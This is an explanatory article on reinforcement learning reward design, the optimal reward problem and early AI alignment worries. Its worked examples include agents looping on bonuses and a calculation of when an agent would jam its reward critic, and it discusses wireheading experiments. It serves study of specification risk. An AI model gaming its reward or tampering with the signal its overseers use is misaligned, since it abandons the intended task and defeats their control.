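# Reward Design Research in Reinforcement Learning and Early AI Alignment Concerns

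## Background: reward, specification risk and two groups of researchers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. A person decides what earns the reward. From the 1990s to the 2010s, a number of academic researchers in the field studied where rewards should come from and what makes one better than another. Over the same years, a smaller and mostly separate group of writers warned that a very capable AI with a badly chosen goal would pursue it anyway, with results nobody wanted. Both groups were writing about the gap between what a score rewards and what the person who chose it wants. Whether the first group foresaw the second group's problem, and why the two had so little contact, depends a good deal on how one defines "reward" and "foresee".

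### Reward and value in a corridor of five squares

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, and receives a new state and a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The reward function assigns numbers to states or actions.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of the field, uses a very small example with five squares in a column. The agent can move up or down, and the episode ends when it enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The three middle squares are A, B and C, from the top down.

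The agent's task is to maximise its return, which is the total of all the rewards to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a delayed reward is worth. At γ = 0 the agent counts only the reward from its next move. Stepping down from C is worth 1, every other move is worth 0, and an agent in B has no reason to prefer up or down. At γ = 1 delay does not reduce a reward's value. Both moves from B are then worth 1, because an agent that goes up to A can still turn round and reach the bottom. At γ = 0.9 the bottom square is worth 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A, and down is the best move from every square.

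Those last three numbers are the values of the three squares, and an agent's estimate of such numbers is its value function. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, they obey a recursion known as Bellman's equation:

V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of R(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to. (If moves can fail, we average over the states where the agent might land.) An agent with no prior information about the corridor can still learn the values by moving through it. It starts with every estimate at 0, and after each move it shifts its estimate for the square it left some fraction of the way, say half, towards the reward it just got plus 0.9 times its estimate for the square it reached. The first time it steps from C to the bottom, its estimate for C rises to 0.5. The next time it moves from B to C, its estimate for B rises to 0.225, although that move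 earned no reward.

The agent works out the values for itself, but somebody else supplies the reward. Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts, one of the founders of the field, wrote in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that the standard mathematics "takes the existence of a reward signal as a given". He thought this was a strength because the theory could advance without anyone settling where rewards come from. He also warned against picturing the agent as a whole robot, since the agent is only the part that learns from reward. The "critic" that issues the reward is outside the agent, though perhaps inside the same robot, so the agent cannot completely control it. This boundary is a modelling convention, and a particular machine may or may not fit it, as discussed below.

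### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, another founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain that the hypothesis matters because, combined with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, it implies that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

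They then asked what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between histories. Four of their conditions are the standard ones for expected utility:

- the ranking covers every pair;
- it contains no cycles;
- it stays the same when one mixes the same third prospect into both sides;
- for any middling outcome, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.

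The fifth condition is about time. In the case without discounting, take two histories, each with an even chance of happening, and put the same extra event in front of one of them. The person must not care which one gets it, even if that means delaying the history they much prefer. If a ranking meets all five conditions, and only then, there is a reward r and a discount γ such that a history that opens with step t and continues as h has the worth

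u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The reward hypothesis holds for only some goals. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate identify three kinds of task that no scalar reward based on the current state and action can express: tasks with several objectives, tasks where the designer wants to avoid risk, and tasks that concern what remains possible as well as what happens. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the hypothesis one of the field's dogmas because a scalar reward cannot express any goal whose parts can't be compared with one another.

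The debate over the reward hypothesis is about whether a suitable reward function exists. Even if Sutton was right about every goal, a designer still has to find that function and write it down, and can get it wrong. In the five-square corridor, a good reward exists, but it is still easy to write a bad one. This gap between a reward existing and a designer writing it correctly is the only part of the debate that the worry about AI goals depends on. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer whose preferences are separate from the agent's. They cite 2009 work by Satinder Singh and others on the optimal reward problem, which is to choose the reward that makes the agent do best by the designer's own measure.

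### Specification risk, reward hacking and wireheading

Specification risk is the risk that a reward function fails to express what the designer wants, so that an agent which maximises it does something unwanted. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) modelled this risk in small grid environments by scoring each agent on two functions. The agent sees the reward function, R, but not the "performance function", R*, which captures what the designers want. The researchers call it a specification problem when the two functions differ.

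In one of their grids, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, with a box in the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down to where it cannot push it back. On the longer route, it pushes the box sideways, which it can still undo. R has no term for the box, while R* subtracts 5 for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. An agent that maximises R therefore takes the short route. Outside a laboratory, nobody has R* written down, including the designer, because it is only whatever the designer would want if asked.

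Reward hacking is scoring highly on the written reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the corridor example, a designer who wants to speed up learning might add a bonus of 0.5 for entering B, since B is on the way down from A. An agent in C can then step down, collect 1 and end the episode, or it can step up to B, collect 0.5, step back to C and repeat this forever. With γ = 0.9, the second plan is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.6, so the best policy never reaches the bottom. Any bonus above 0.19 has the same effect. Murphy's example is a soccer player rewarded for touching the ball, who might learn to touch it repeatedly and ignore the match. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a third example, a boat race in which the agent gets points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and can loop over them without completing a lap.

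Wireheading is gaining reward by seizing or altering the signal or its source instead of doing the task. The name alludes to wires in the reward areas of a brain. The software demo *AIXIjs* (2017) has a grid with one tile where the agent can rewrite its own sensors so that every reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶. If that tile were at A, no reward maximiser that knew about it would ever walk down. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) attributes the problem to reinforcement learning itself, which gives a generally intelligent agent an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor". Barto's diagram places the critic beyond the agent's full control, and wireheading can happen in a machine where that is false.

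People draw the line between reward hacking and wireheading in different places. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) counts wireheading as a kind of reward hacking but treats it separately because it needs a different fix. A better-written reward fixes the corridor example, but the tile example requires a design in which the agent cannot get at the reward signal.

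Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, treats reward hacking and wireheading as separate exploits and tests both in the same small world. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it gets extra reward for relieving three simulated needs. Each pick-up relieves a need, so the agent can hack the reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. It can wirehead by pressing a button that sets all the needs to zero. The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it.

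Giving up on the task was a mistake even by the agent's own score. The needs can add at most 0.75 to that score in an episode, however often the agent presses the button. Metoyer calculated afterwards that the best behaviour is to press the button once or twice and then finish the task, for a total above 1.4. The agents gave up because the learning algorithm got stuck, not because the reward favoured giving up. This complicates the usual argument, as in *AIXIjs*, that wireheading is almost by definition rational for a reward maximiser. Evidently a button of this kind can also lead an agent to abandon the task when doing so is irrational.

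### The two groups

The reward-design researchers were academics, mostly computer scientists and some psychologists. Barto, Singh, the psychologist Richard Lewis and Singh's student Jonathan Sorg formed one cluster. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in Munich and later Lugano, had started earlier and largely on his own. The researchers published at the main machine learning conferences, ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS), at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, and at meetings on developmental robotics, a field that aims to build robots that learn somewhat as children do. Much of their interest came from psychology. Animals explore and play even when they get no food for it. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, and the researchers wanted machines to do something similar.

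The early alignment writers were a more varied group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, wrote online essays. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who was then at Oxford. Steve Omohundro and Bill Hibbard are computer scientists who wrote for the small research community around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Everitt and Hutter presented their paper at that community's own conference in 2016. Other work appeared as reports from institutes, mostly the one Yudkowsky helped to found. These writers were all concerned with a machine much more capable than its makers, acting on a goal they had got wrong.

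The main dates run as follows.

- **1991.** Schmidhuber publishes a way to give a learning agent curiosity. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulate creatures that both evolve and learn.
- **1999.** Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell prove which kind of bonus leaves an agent's best behaviour unchanged.
- **2000.** Ng and Russell publish on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from behaviour. Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
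- **2004.** Sutton states the reward hypothesis. Barto, Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez present their first paper on intrinsically motivated learning, at a conference on developmental learning.
- **2008.** Omohundro discusses wireheading in a paper for the first AGI conference.
- **2009–2010.** Singh, Lewis and Barto ask where rewards come from, at the Cognitive Science Society. Sorg, Singh and Lewis follow at ICML.
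- **2012.** Barto finishes his chapter on intrinsic motivation. Hibbard writes about wireheading.
- **2014.** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2016.** Dario Amodei and colleagues, machine learning researchers themselves, put reward hacking and wireheading on a list of concrete problems in AI safety.
- **2017.** Leike and colleagues release their gridworlds at DeepMind.
- **2018.** Yuri Burda and colleagues give a curious agent a noisy television and a button to change the channel, and its learning slows drastically.

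By 2025, the two lines of research appeared close together in Murphy's survey. It describes Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and within a page or two it discusses the example of the soccer player who keeps touching the ball, alongside the theorem from 1999.

### Five tests of anticipation

Saying that someone anticipated a worry can mean very little or a great deal. Five questions help clarify what it means for a particular author.

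1. Did the author note that a written reward can miss what the designer wants?
2. Did the author report a case, with an actual agent that did the wrong thing?
3. Did the author formalise the gap, for instance by writing the designer's objective and the agent's reward as two separate functions?
4. Did the author offer a remedy?
5. Did the author argue that the danger grows as agents become more capable?

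The fifth does not follow from the other four, as the corridor shows. With the 0.5 bonus for entering B still in place, an agent in C that can plan only one move ahead compares 0.5 for going up with 1 for going down, so it goes down and finishes. An agent that can plan three moves ahead goes up instead, because going up to B, back to C and then down is worth 0.5 + 0.81, or 1.31. It makes the same choice each time it returns to C, so it never finishes. The reward is identical in both cases, but only the agent that plans less far ahead does what the designer wanted. A researcher could publish a dozen cases of bonuses that misfire, and a theorem about how to avoid them, without mentioning that the same reward can work for a weaker planner and fail for a stronger one.

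Influence is hard to trace from published papers. They show what researchers were willing to print at the time, but not what they discussed informally, and speculation is usually the first thing cut when a referee complains about length. A citation shows that an author knew of a work, or that a reviewer insisted on it, but not that the idea came from there. A missing citation proves even less, since people do have the same idea independently. Metoyer cites both Singh's work on reward and the literature on wireheading, which shows that someone had read both by 2026 but not who was reading whom in 2009. Barto thanks the National Science Foundation and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which shows who funded the work but not whether either agency had a view on runaway machines. The only evidence of motives is what people have said about themselves, often years later, when they already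 knew how things had turned out.

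## Theory: where reward comes from and whose goals it encodes

Most reinforcement learning projects start from a task and derive the reward from it, such as 1 for a win at backgammon and 0 for a loss. Much of the research on where reward comes from started with agents that had no task yet and first needed to learn about their surroundings. Someone has to invent a reward for that learning itself, which is easy to do badly.

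### Curiosity as a reward

Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) described an agent with a world model and a controller. The world model predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action, and the controller chooses the actions. The designer wants an accurate model, so the controller's reward should lead the agent to places where the model has something to learn.

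A reward for correct predictions would not do this, because the agent could get the most reward by staying where it already knew what would happen. An earlier scheme, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, instead rewarded the controller whenever the model's predictions were wrong, so the controller sought out surprises. As the model learned to predict them, the reward fell, and the controller got "bored" and moved on. By 1991 he had found the flaw. Some events are random and no model can learn to predict them, so a controller rewarded for errors will keep going back to them.

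Two lamps illustrate the difference. One switch always lights its lamp, and the other lights its lamp at random half the time. The model predicts each outcome with a number from 0 (dark) to 1 (lit). Its prediction starts at 0.5 for both lamps and moves halfway towards the outcome after each press. The error, which is the distance between prediction and outcome, halves with each press for the reliable lamp. For the random lamp, it averages 0.5 whatever the model predicts, because a prediction of p is off by 1 − p half the time and by p the other half.

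| What earns the reward | Reliable lamp, press by press | Random lamp, average per press |
|---|---|---|
| Being right (1 minus the error) | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, rising towards 1 | 0.5 |
| Being wrong (the error) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, falling towards 0 | 0.5 |
| Improving (the fall in expected error) | 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, falling towards 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for correct predictions keeps pressing the reliable switch forever, even when it has nothing left to learn. If it is rewarded for prediction errors instead, it ends up at the random switch and stays there. Rewarding improvement makes the agent soon leave both switches and look for something else. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, singles out the same feature of the 1991 rule, which rewards the agent only for predicting better than before, not for being correct.

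To put the rule into practice, Schmidhuber added a component that learns to estimate how wrong the world model will be in each situation. After each step this component revises its estimate, and the amount by which the estimate falls, Δ, is the controller's curiosity reward. (If the estimate rises, the reward is negative.) From time t₀ onwards, the controller tries to maximise the expected value of

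Σ γ^(t − t₀) Δ(t + 1), summed over all t from t₀

If the agent also has an ordinary task, the reward for the task is added to Δ at each step.

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiments in a simulated world of 100 states that responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the fixed part fell up to ten times faster with a curious controller than with one that moved at random. This is evidence that the new reward works. The paper reports no run with the old reward, so it doesn't show experimentally that the old one failed. Schmidhuber found that fault by reasoning. Burda and colleagues more or less ran the missing experiment in 2018 with their noisy television.

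The improvement reward also has a loophole. The controller gains or loses reward only when the estimate changes for its current situation. In a neural network, learning about one region can push the estimate for another region back up. The controller loses no reward for this increase, so it can earn reward again by relearning the same thing.

Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used surprise for a different purpose, which was to build up a stock of skills. Their agent had an eye, a hand and a movable marker in a simulated playroom. The room held a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey, and two blocks that turned music on and off. The programmers decided in advance which events were interesting, namely changes in light and sound. The first time one of these events happened, the agent set up a new skill for causing it, a kind of subroutine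 with its own policy, and a model that predicted where the skill would lead. The reward for the event was proportional to

1 − P(s′ | s)

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that the skill's model gave to the state that actually followed. The agent therefore flicked the light on and off until it could do so reliably, by which time the reward had shrunk, and then turned to harder things. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings, which takes fourteen steps from scratch. An agent with the surprise reward learned to produce the cry far more easily than an agent that earned reward for the cry alone.

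This rewards the agent for being wrong, so the objection from 1991 applies. A light that came on at random would probably keep rewarding the agent forever, though the playroom has no such light. The three researchers said that their reward was one of the simplest possible and had many limitations. They also argued that designers should find it "largely unnecessary" to handcraft a new motivational system for every problem. The playroom supports this only in part. One reward worked for all the skills, but somebody still had to choose light and sound as the things worth noticing, and an agent with a different list would have learned different skills.

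By 2007 there were enough of these rewards for the developmental roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan to publish a typology. *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg's 2011 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, describes their candidates as signals with no connection to any external goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan judged the resulting behaviour by whether it developed sensibly, with the agent taking on the most learnable things first and more complex ones later, rather than by its score on a task.

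Without a task to score, the purpose of curiosity is unclear, and researchers disagreed about it. Barto held that prediction is useful only because it helps an agent control things. People can't control the weather, for example, but a forecast tells them when to carry an umbrella. He thought Schmidhuber would say the reverse, that control is a by-product of the search for better predictions, and he left the question open. They disagreed about the designer's objective. Two designers could give their agents the same curiosity reward, but one would test for accurate predictions and the other for useful skills.

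### A critic inside the organism

The usual textbook diagram has two boxes, an agent and an environment, with the critic that issues the reward in the environment. This does not fit curiosity well, since nothing in the outside world rewards surprise, so Chentanez and colleagues redrew the diagram.

They split the environment into an external environment, which is the world outside the animal or robot, and an internal environment, which is everything inside it except the part that learns from reward. The internal environment includes the senses, the muscles and the critic. Together with the learner, it makes up the organism. The learner makes decisions, such as to go left, and the internal environment turns them into movements. In this model, a pat on the head is only a stimulus, which the critic turns into a numerical reward.

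*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues with the same main title as the playroom paper, explains why ordinary rewards cannot be classed as external and those from curiosity and play as internal. All of an animal's reward signals come from inside it, and nearly all of them depend on both its internal state and its environment. The reward from food, for example, depends on how hungry the animal is. The psychologist Harry Harlow's monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward, and how rewarding they found the work depended at least partly on the puzzle.

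Sorg concluded that a robot's surroundings rarely contain a source of the right reward, so the designer also has to build the critic that computes it. The reward function then usually runs on the same computer as the agent.

Barto's remark that the learner "cannot exert complete control" over its reward comes from this picture. The remark is true of the boundary as he drew it, because a learner can directly revise its value estimates but not its reward. Lacking complete control does not rule out wireheading, however. A reinforcement learner's purpose is to influence its reward, and a small amount of control over the critic can be enough to make tampering the best policy.

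Suppose that an agent earns 0.1 per step by working at its task, that no reward can exceed 1, and that γ = 0.9. Working forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9), which is 1. The agent can also spend a step trying to jam the critic at its maximum. It earns nothing on that step, and the attempt succeeds one time in fifty. A jammed critic pays 1 per step from then on, which is worth 10, so a policy of trying until it works has a value V with

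V = 0.9 × (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × V)

This gives V ≈ 1.5, and an agent that maximises its reward gives up the task. If an attempt succeeds only one time in a hundred, V is about 0.83 and the agent keeps working. The agent is far from complete control in both cases. Its choice depends on how its chance of success compares with the reward from the task.

Barto also described several ways a learner could gain some control over its reward, although he was not discussing wireheading. Besides movements, its decisions can include "the adjustment of a processing parameter" in the internal environment, which contains the critic. A thought or memory can trigger a reward signal without any outside event. The learner's own policy, value function and world model can also affect its reward, which Barto welcomed because it allowed for many interesting reward functions. But if a learner is rewarded for its model's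 errors and its decisions affect what the model learns, it can increase its reward by keeping the model inaccurate, without altering the critic.

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work for electrical stimulation of the brain. Wireheading takes its name from these animals, and Barto cited the finding, along with research on food preferences, as evidence that animals do not act only to meet bodily needs. He saw reinforcement learning's ability to account for brain stimulation and addictive drugs as a point in its favour. The redrawn diagram permits wireheading, as when a person takes a drug. The learner decides to take it, the muscles act on the outside world, and the drug then alters the critic.

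He made the remark about control in parentheses, in a list of conclusions about how to read the diagram, so it would be unfair to treat it as a claim about safety. But the redrawn diagram makes the danger easier to see than the old one, because it puts the critic inside a machine whose other parts the learner already operates.

### Fitness as the outside score

Evolution explains what an animal's critic rewards. Barto and his colleagues concluded that curiosity is a primary reward, one that an animal has from birth, like the reward for eating. In the 1940s, Clark Hull had argued that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things an animal has learned to associate with meeting those needs. On his theory, curiosity would have to be learned, but the evidence went against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring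 with food. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. A learned reward also wears off unless the original reward sometimes follows it, whereas the urge to explore does not.

In 2006, the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels asked why people care about anything besides having successful descendants, if that is all that counts in evolution. According to Sorg, their answer was that people are not good enough at processing information. For example, many people stay afraid of a snake after being told it is harmless. Since people are bad at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal, a general fear of snakes serves them better than a desire for descendants combined with careful thought.

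Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures of 1991 were an early attempt to study this on a computer. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, placed that work close to their own but saw two differences. What evolved in the earlier simulation was secondary reward, meaning the sense of which situations are promising that a reinforcement learner normally works out for itself. There was also no general theory behind it. Singh and colleagues supplied one, and it has four ingredients:

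- an agent A, with a fixed way of learning;
- a set of reward functions that A could have;
- a probability distribution over environments;
- a fitness function F, which gives a single score to a history h, the record of everything that happens in an agent's life.

Pick a reward function r from the set and draw an environment at random. Let A live and learn there with r as its reward, and then score the resulting history. The optimal reward function is

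r* = the r in the set for which the expected value of F(h) is highest

The agent learns only from the reward during its lifetime, while the fitness function scores that lifetime as a whole. Singh and colleagues put almost no restrictions on the framework's components, and they left open how to find the optimal reward function r*, whether by evolution or by exhaustive computer search.

A reward function is optimal only for a particular agent and a particular range of environments. A faster learner in the same environments may need a different one. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to reflect what stays the same across environments, and the learned value function to reflect what is specific to the environment the agent was born into. In Barto's example, if food tends to turn up in places with certain fixed features, evolution may make those features rewarding. Unless food has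 been in a particular spot for many generations, evolution will not make that spot rewarding, and the animal has to learn it for itself.

Barto also drew a parallel between learned value and evolved reward. A good early move in backgammon earns no reward under the rules, but a program such as TD-Gammon learns to assign it a high value because it leads to wins. Similarly, play produces no offspring, but it tended to help the ancestors who enjoyed it. He concluded that no sharp line separates extrinsic rewards such as food from intrinsic ones such as play. They differ in how long and uncertain the causal chain is between the rewarded behaviour and reproduction.

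This account implies that every reward is a proxy for something else, reliable only under the conditions that produced it. High average fitness across one set of environments doesn't guarantee high fitness in a different set. If features that once indicated food start to appear without it, the agent will still seek them out, and its fitness will suffer.

The theory was easier to state for evolution than it would be for a human designer, who has a goal and can write it down wrongly. An animal's reward can be a poor guide to fitness, but fitness does not stand in for any further goal, because nobody chose it and evolution has no goals.

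### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put a designer in the place of evolution and asked, "Should the artificial agent's goals be the same as the agent designer's goals?" They said people seldom raised this question because standard practice confounds the two sets of goals by using one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its behavior. They proposed using two functions. The objective reward function represents what the designer wants, and the agent learns from an internal reward function, which the designer chooses so that the agent does as well as possible on the objective one.

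Giving an agent a different score can help it, even though, as Sorg admitted in his thesis, an agent that is bad at maximising one score will generally be bad at maximising another. The corridor of five squares shows how. The objective this time is exactly what the designer wants, which is 1 for reaching the bottom and 0 for everything else. An agent that looks only one move ahead can see the reward from C, but not from A or B, where it moves at random. If it starts in A, it reaches the bottom one time in three and otherwise leaves by the top. If an internal reward adds 0.1 for entering B and 0.2 for entering C, the agent walks straight down from A every time. The designer does not care about B or C, but the bonuses make up for the agent's inability to plan further ahead.

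Sorg and colleagues called an agent "bounded" if limits of this kind keep it from doing as well as possible. To compare bounded and unbounded agents, they defined six types of agent. Each type's reward is either the objective itself or the best available internal reward. Its other settings, such as its learning rate and how far ahead it plans, are the ones the designer happens to favour, the best the designer's resources allow, or the best possible.

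| | Settings the designer favours | Best affordable settings | Best settings without any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective as the reward** | A: the conventional agent | B | C |
| **Best internal reward** | D | E: the best agent the designer could hope to build | F: the best agent possible |

All six are scored by the designer's objective. Moving right or down in the table gives the designer a larger set to choose from, so the score cannot fall, provided that the available internal rewards include the objective itself. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. These orderings do not settle whether D beats B, that is, whether effort is better spent on a better reward or on better settings. Sorg left the comparison of costs to future work.

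The orderings follow from the definitions, but two further claims follow less directly. The main one is that E often does strictly better than B, so a designer who cannot improve the agent can still gain from a better reward. The evidence for this comes from simulations, which the next section covers. The other is a conjecture that a separate reward no longer has an advantage once the limits on the agent are gone. The paper states this as E and F performing equally well, but the reason it gives concerns C and F. Sorg compared C and F in his thesis a year later, where he stated the conjecture as fact.

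His reason is that, without limits, the designer can choose any rule for turning past experience into actions. One of those rules does best on the objective, and an agent that has the objective as its reward and maximises it perfectly will do equally well, so no other reward can do better. Sorg and colleagues inferred that internal rewards contribute less and less as the range of available agents expands. But an agent that cannot plan at all acts at random whatever its reward is, so they expected the benefit to be greatest somewhere between these extremes.

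Short of that limit, bonuses that help a weak agent can trap a stronger one. With bonuses of 0.1 and 0.2, an agent in C that looks three moves ahead values a detour through B at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.09 and going down at once at 1, so it prefers the detour and never finishes. Bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02 would have been safe for both agents, but a designer who tested only the weaker agent could not have known which pair to pick, since that agent gets a perfect score with either.

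For Sorg, this would be a reason to solve the problem again for each new agent, because he stressed that the best reward depends on the agent's limits. Some bonuses fade by themselves, such as one that shrinks each time the agent returns to the same place. But Sorg and colleagues argued that agents with some kinds of limits should never stop exploring, and so need a bonus that never fades. Potential-based shaping adds bonuses without changing which behaviour is best. It would have prevented the loop in the corridor, but Sorg found that for some limited agents the best bonus is not of this kind.

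An internal reward can even contradict the designer's objective. In one of Sorg's simulated worlds, a fish is worth 25 times as much as a worm to the designer, but for agents with a certain lifespan, the best internal reward punishes eating fish. Anyone who tried to infer such an agent's purpose from its reward would wrongly conclude that it was meant to avoid fish.

Sorg also showed that a reward function need not describe a goal at all. For any policy π one can write

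R(s, a) = 0 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

The only way to maximise this is to follow π, whatever the environment, so the reward amounts to a set of orders. At the other end of the scale is a reward of 1 in some goal state and 0 elsewhere. Any behaviour might be best for that reward, depending on the environment. Designers can choose any point in between, and Sorg observed that the less limited an agent is, the better it does with goal-like rewards, which he meant as an advantage. These rewards also leave the means up to the agent, so a designer who uses them runs a greater risk that the agent will use means nobody thought to rule out.

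### When the objective is wrong

So far we have assumed that the objective is correct. Now suppose the designer of the corridor still wants the agent to reach the bottom, but the objective itself, as written, includes a bonus of 0.5 for entering B. As before, an unlimited agent in C loops forever, and an agent that looks only one move ahead goes straight down. Under the written objective, the unlimited agent scores about 2.6 and the limited agent scores 1. The ordering still holds, but only the limited agent has done what the designer wanted.

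Solving the optimal reward problem would make things worse. The search would look for an internal reward that raises the limited agent's written score. One such reward gives 2 for entering B, 1 for entering C and 1 for the bottom. With it, the agent goes up from C, comes back down, and repeats this forever. The agent had been too short-sighted to exploit the designer's mistake, but the new reward leads it to do so.

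The conjecture still holds in this example. An unlimited agent gains nothing from a separate reward because it already gets the highest possible score on the mistaken objective. Sorg also concludes that designers have less to gain from reward design as agents improve, which is good news only if the objective is right. Daniel Dewey, an early alignment writer, argued the opposite in 2014, that reward design becomes harder and more important as agents become more capable.

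Describing a mistake of this kind requires three functions: what the designer wants, the objective the designer writes down, and the reward the agent learns from. Sorg and colleagues distinguished the written objective from the agent's reward, and treated the written objective as what the designer wants. Leike and colleagues' gridworlds instead distinguish what the designer wants (R*) from the reward the agent learns from (R). Solving the optimal reward problem requires an objective that a computer can evaluate repeatedly, and R* is never available in that form outside a laboratory.

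The method could still reduce specification risk for people who can reliably tell good behaviour from bad when they see it but cannot predict which reward will produce it. If such a person could score enough examples, a search could find the reward for them, and all the risk would lie in the scoring. In the gridworld with the box, a search that used R* as its objective would soon reject any reward that led the agent to push the box into a corner.

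Sorg acknowledged on the fourth page of his thesis that designers get their objectives wrong. In his example, the designer of a driving agent punishes it for crashing and rewards it for reaching its destination, but must also decide whether to penalize speeding, driving on the shoulder, or changing lanes too often. Designers often build an agent that achieves its goals, he wrote, and only then discover that "its goals were defined poorly". The agent drives on the shoulder "because it has not been told not to". It has learned correctly from a reward that omits something the designer cares about.

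Sorg spent about half a page on the difficulty. He named the research area that deals with it, preference elicitation, and linked that area to inverse reinforcement learning, citing Ng and Russell's 2000 paper and several later ones. He then wrote that the problem "is not the focus of this dissertation" and that he would assume designers understand their own preferences. That was a reasonable way to limit a thesis, particularly as other people were working on the problem. But he does not seem to have kept thinking about it. The last chapter has six headings for future work, including how much work it takes to design rewards and settings with several agents, and none is about designers who are mistaken about what they want.

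### How these authors do on the five tests

| | Noted that a reward can miss | Reported a case | Formalised the gap | Offered a remedy | Said that the danger grows with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, 1991 | Yes, about his own earlier reward | No | No | Yes: reward improvement | No |
| Chentanez and colleagues, 2004 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues, 2009 | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Yes, between reward and fitness | Yes: search for a better reward | No |
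| Sorg and colleagues, 2010 | No | No | Yes, but with a correct objective | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Sorg, 2011 | Yes: the car on the shoulder | Only at second hand | As in 2010 | He referred readers to other work | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. Singh and colleagues are credited with a case because some of their simulated agents earned so much reward for not being thirsty that they ended up with low fitness. But those rewards were among thousands tried in an automatic search, so nobody had chosen one and then been surprised by the result. Sorg's second-hand case is another team's simulated bicycle, which went in circles because of a badly calibrated bonus.

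Schmidhuber probably had the clearest success. He proposed a reward, worked out how an agent would exploit it, and replaced it within about a year. The harm he had in mind was wasted training time.

The capability column is empty, understandably in Sorg's case. If the objective is right, a stronger maximiser is always an improvement. Greater capability becomes dangerous only when the objective is wrong, and Sorg had set that possibility aside on page four.

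## Simulations: what searching for good rewards found

The evidence that a limited agent can gain from a separate reward comes from simulations, most of them by Singh, Sorg and their colleagues between 2009 and 2014. The researchers usually tried many reward functions on the same learner in a small world and kept the one that scored best. They mainly wanted to know what the winning reward looked like, and wrote much less about the losing rewards, which are more relevant to specification risk.

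### Food and water

In the first experiment, by Singh and colleagues, the agent lived on a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Food was in one corner and water in another. Their positions varied between agents but stayed fixed throughout each agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry, which meant one point per meal because hunger returned after a single step. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step.

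The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Its reward could depend only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. By trying different values between −1 and 1 for the four combinations, the researchers arrived at 3,240 reward functions, and they tested them all. This one did best:

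| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the agent's reward by 0.04, although thirst is not part of the fitness function. Rewarding only eating would be enough for an agent with unlimited time, because it would eventually learn through Q-learning that drinking leads to meals. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

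The researchers compared this winner with the best fitness-based reward, which could distinguish only between hungry and not hungry. Every reward function that beat the fitness-based one penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than ignoring thirst.

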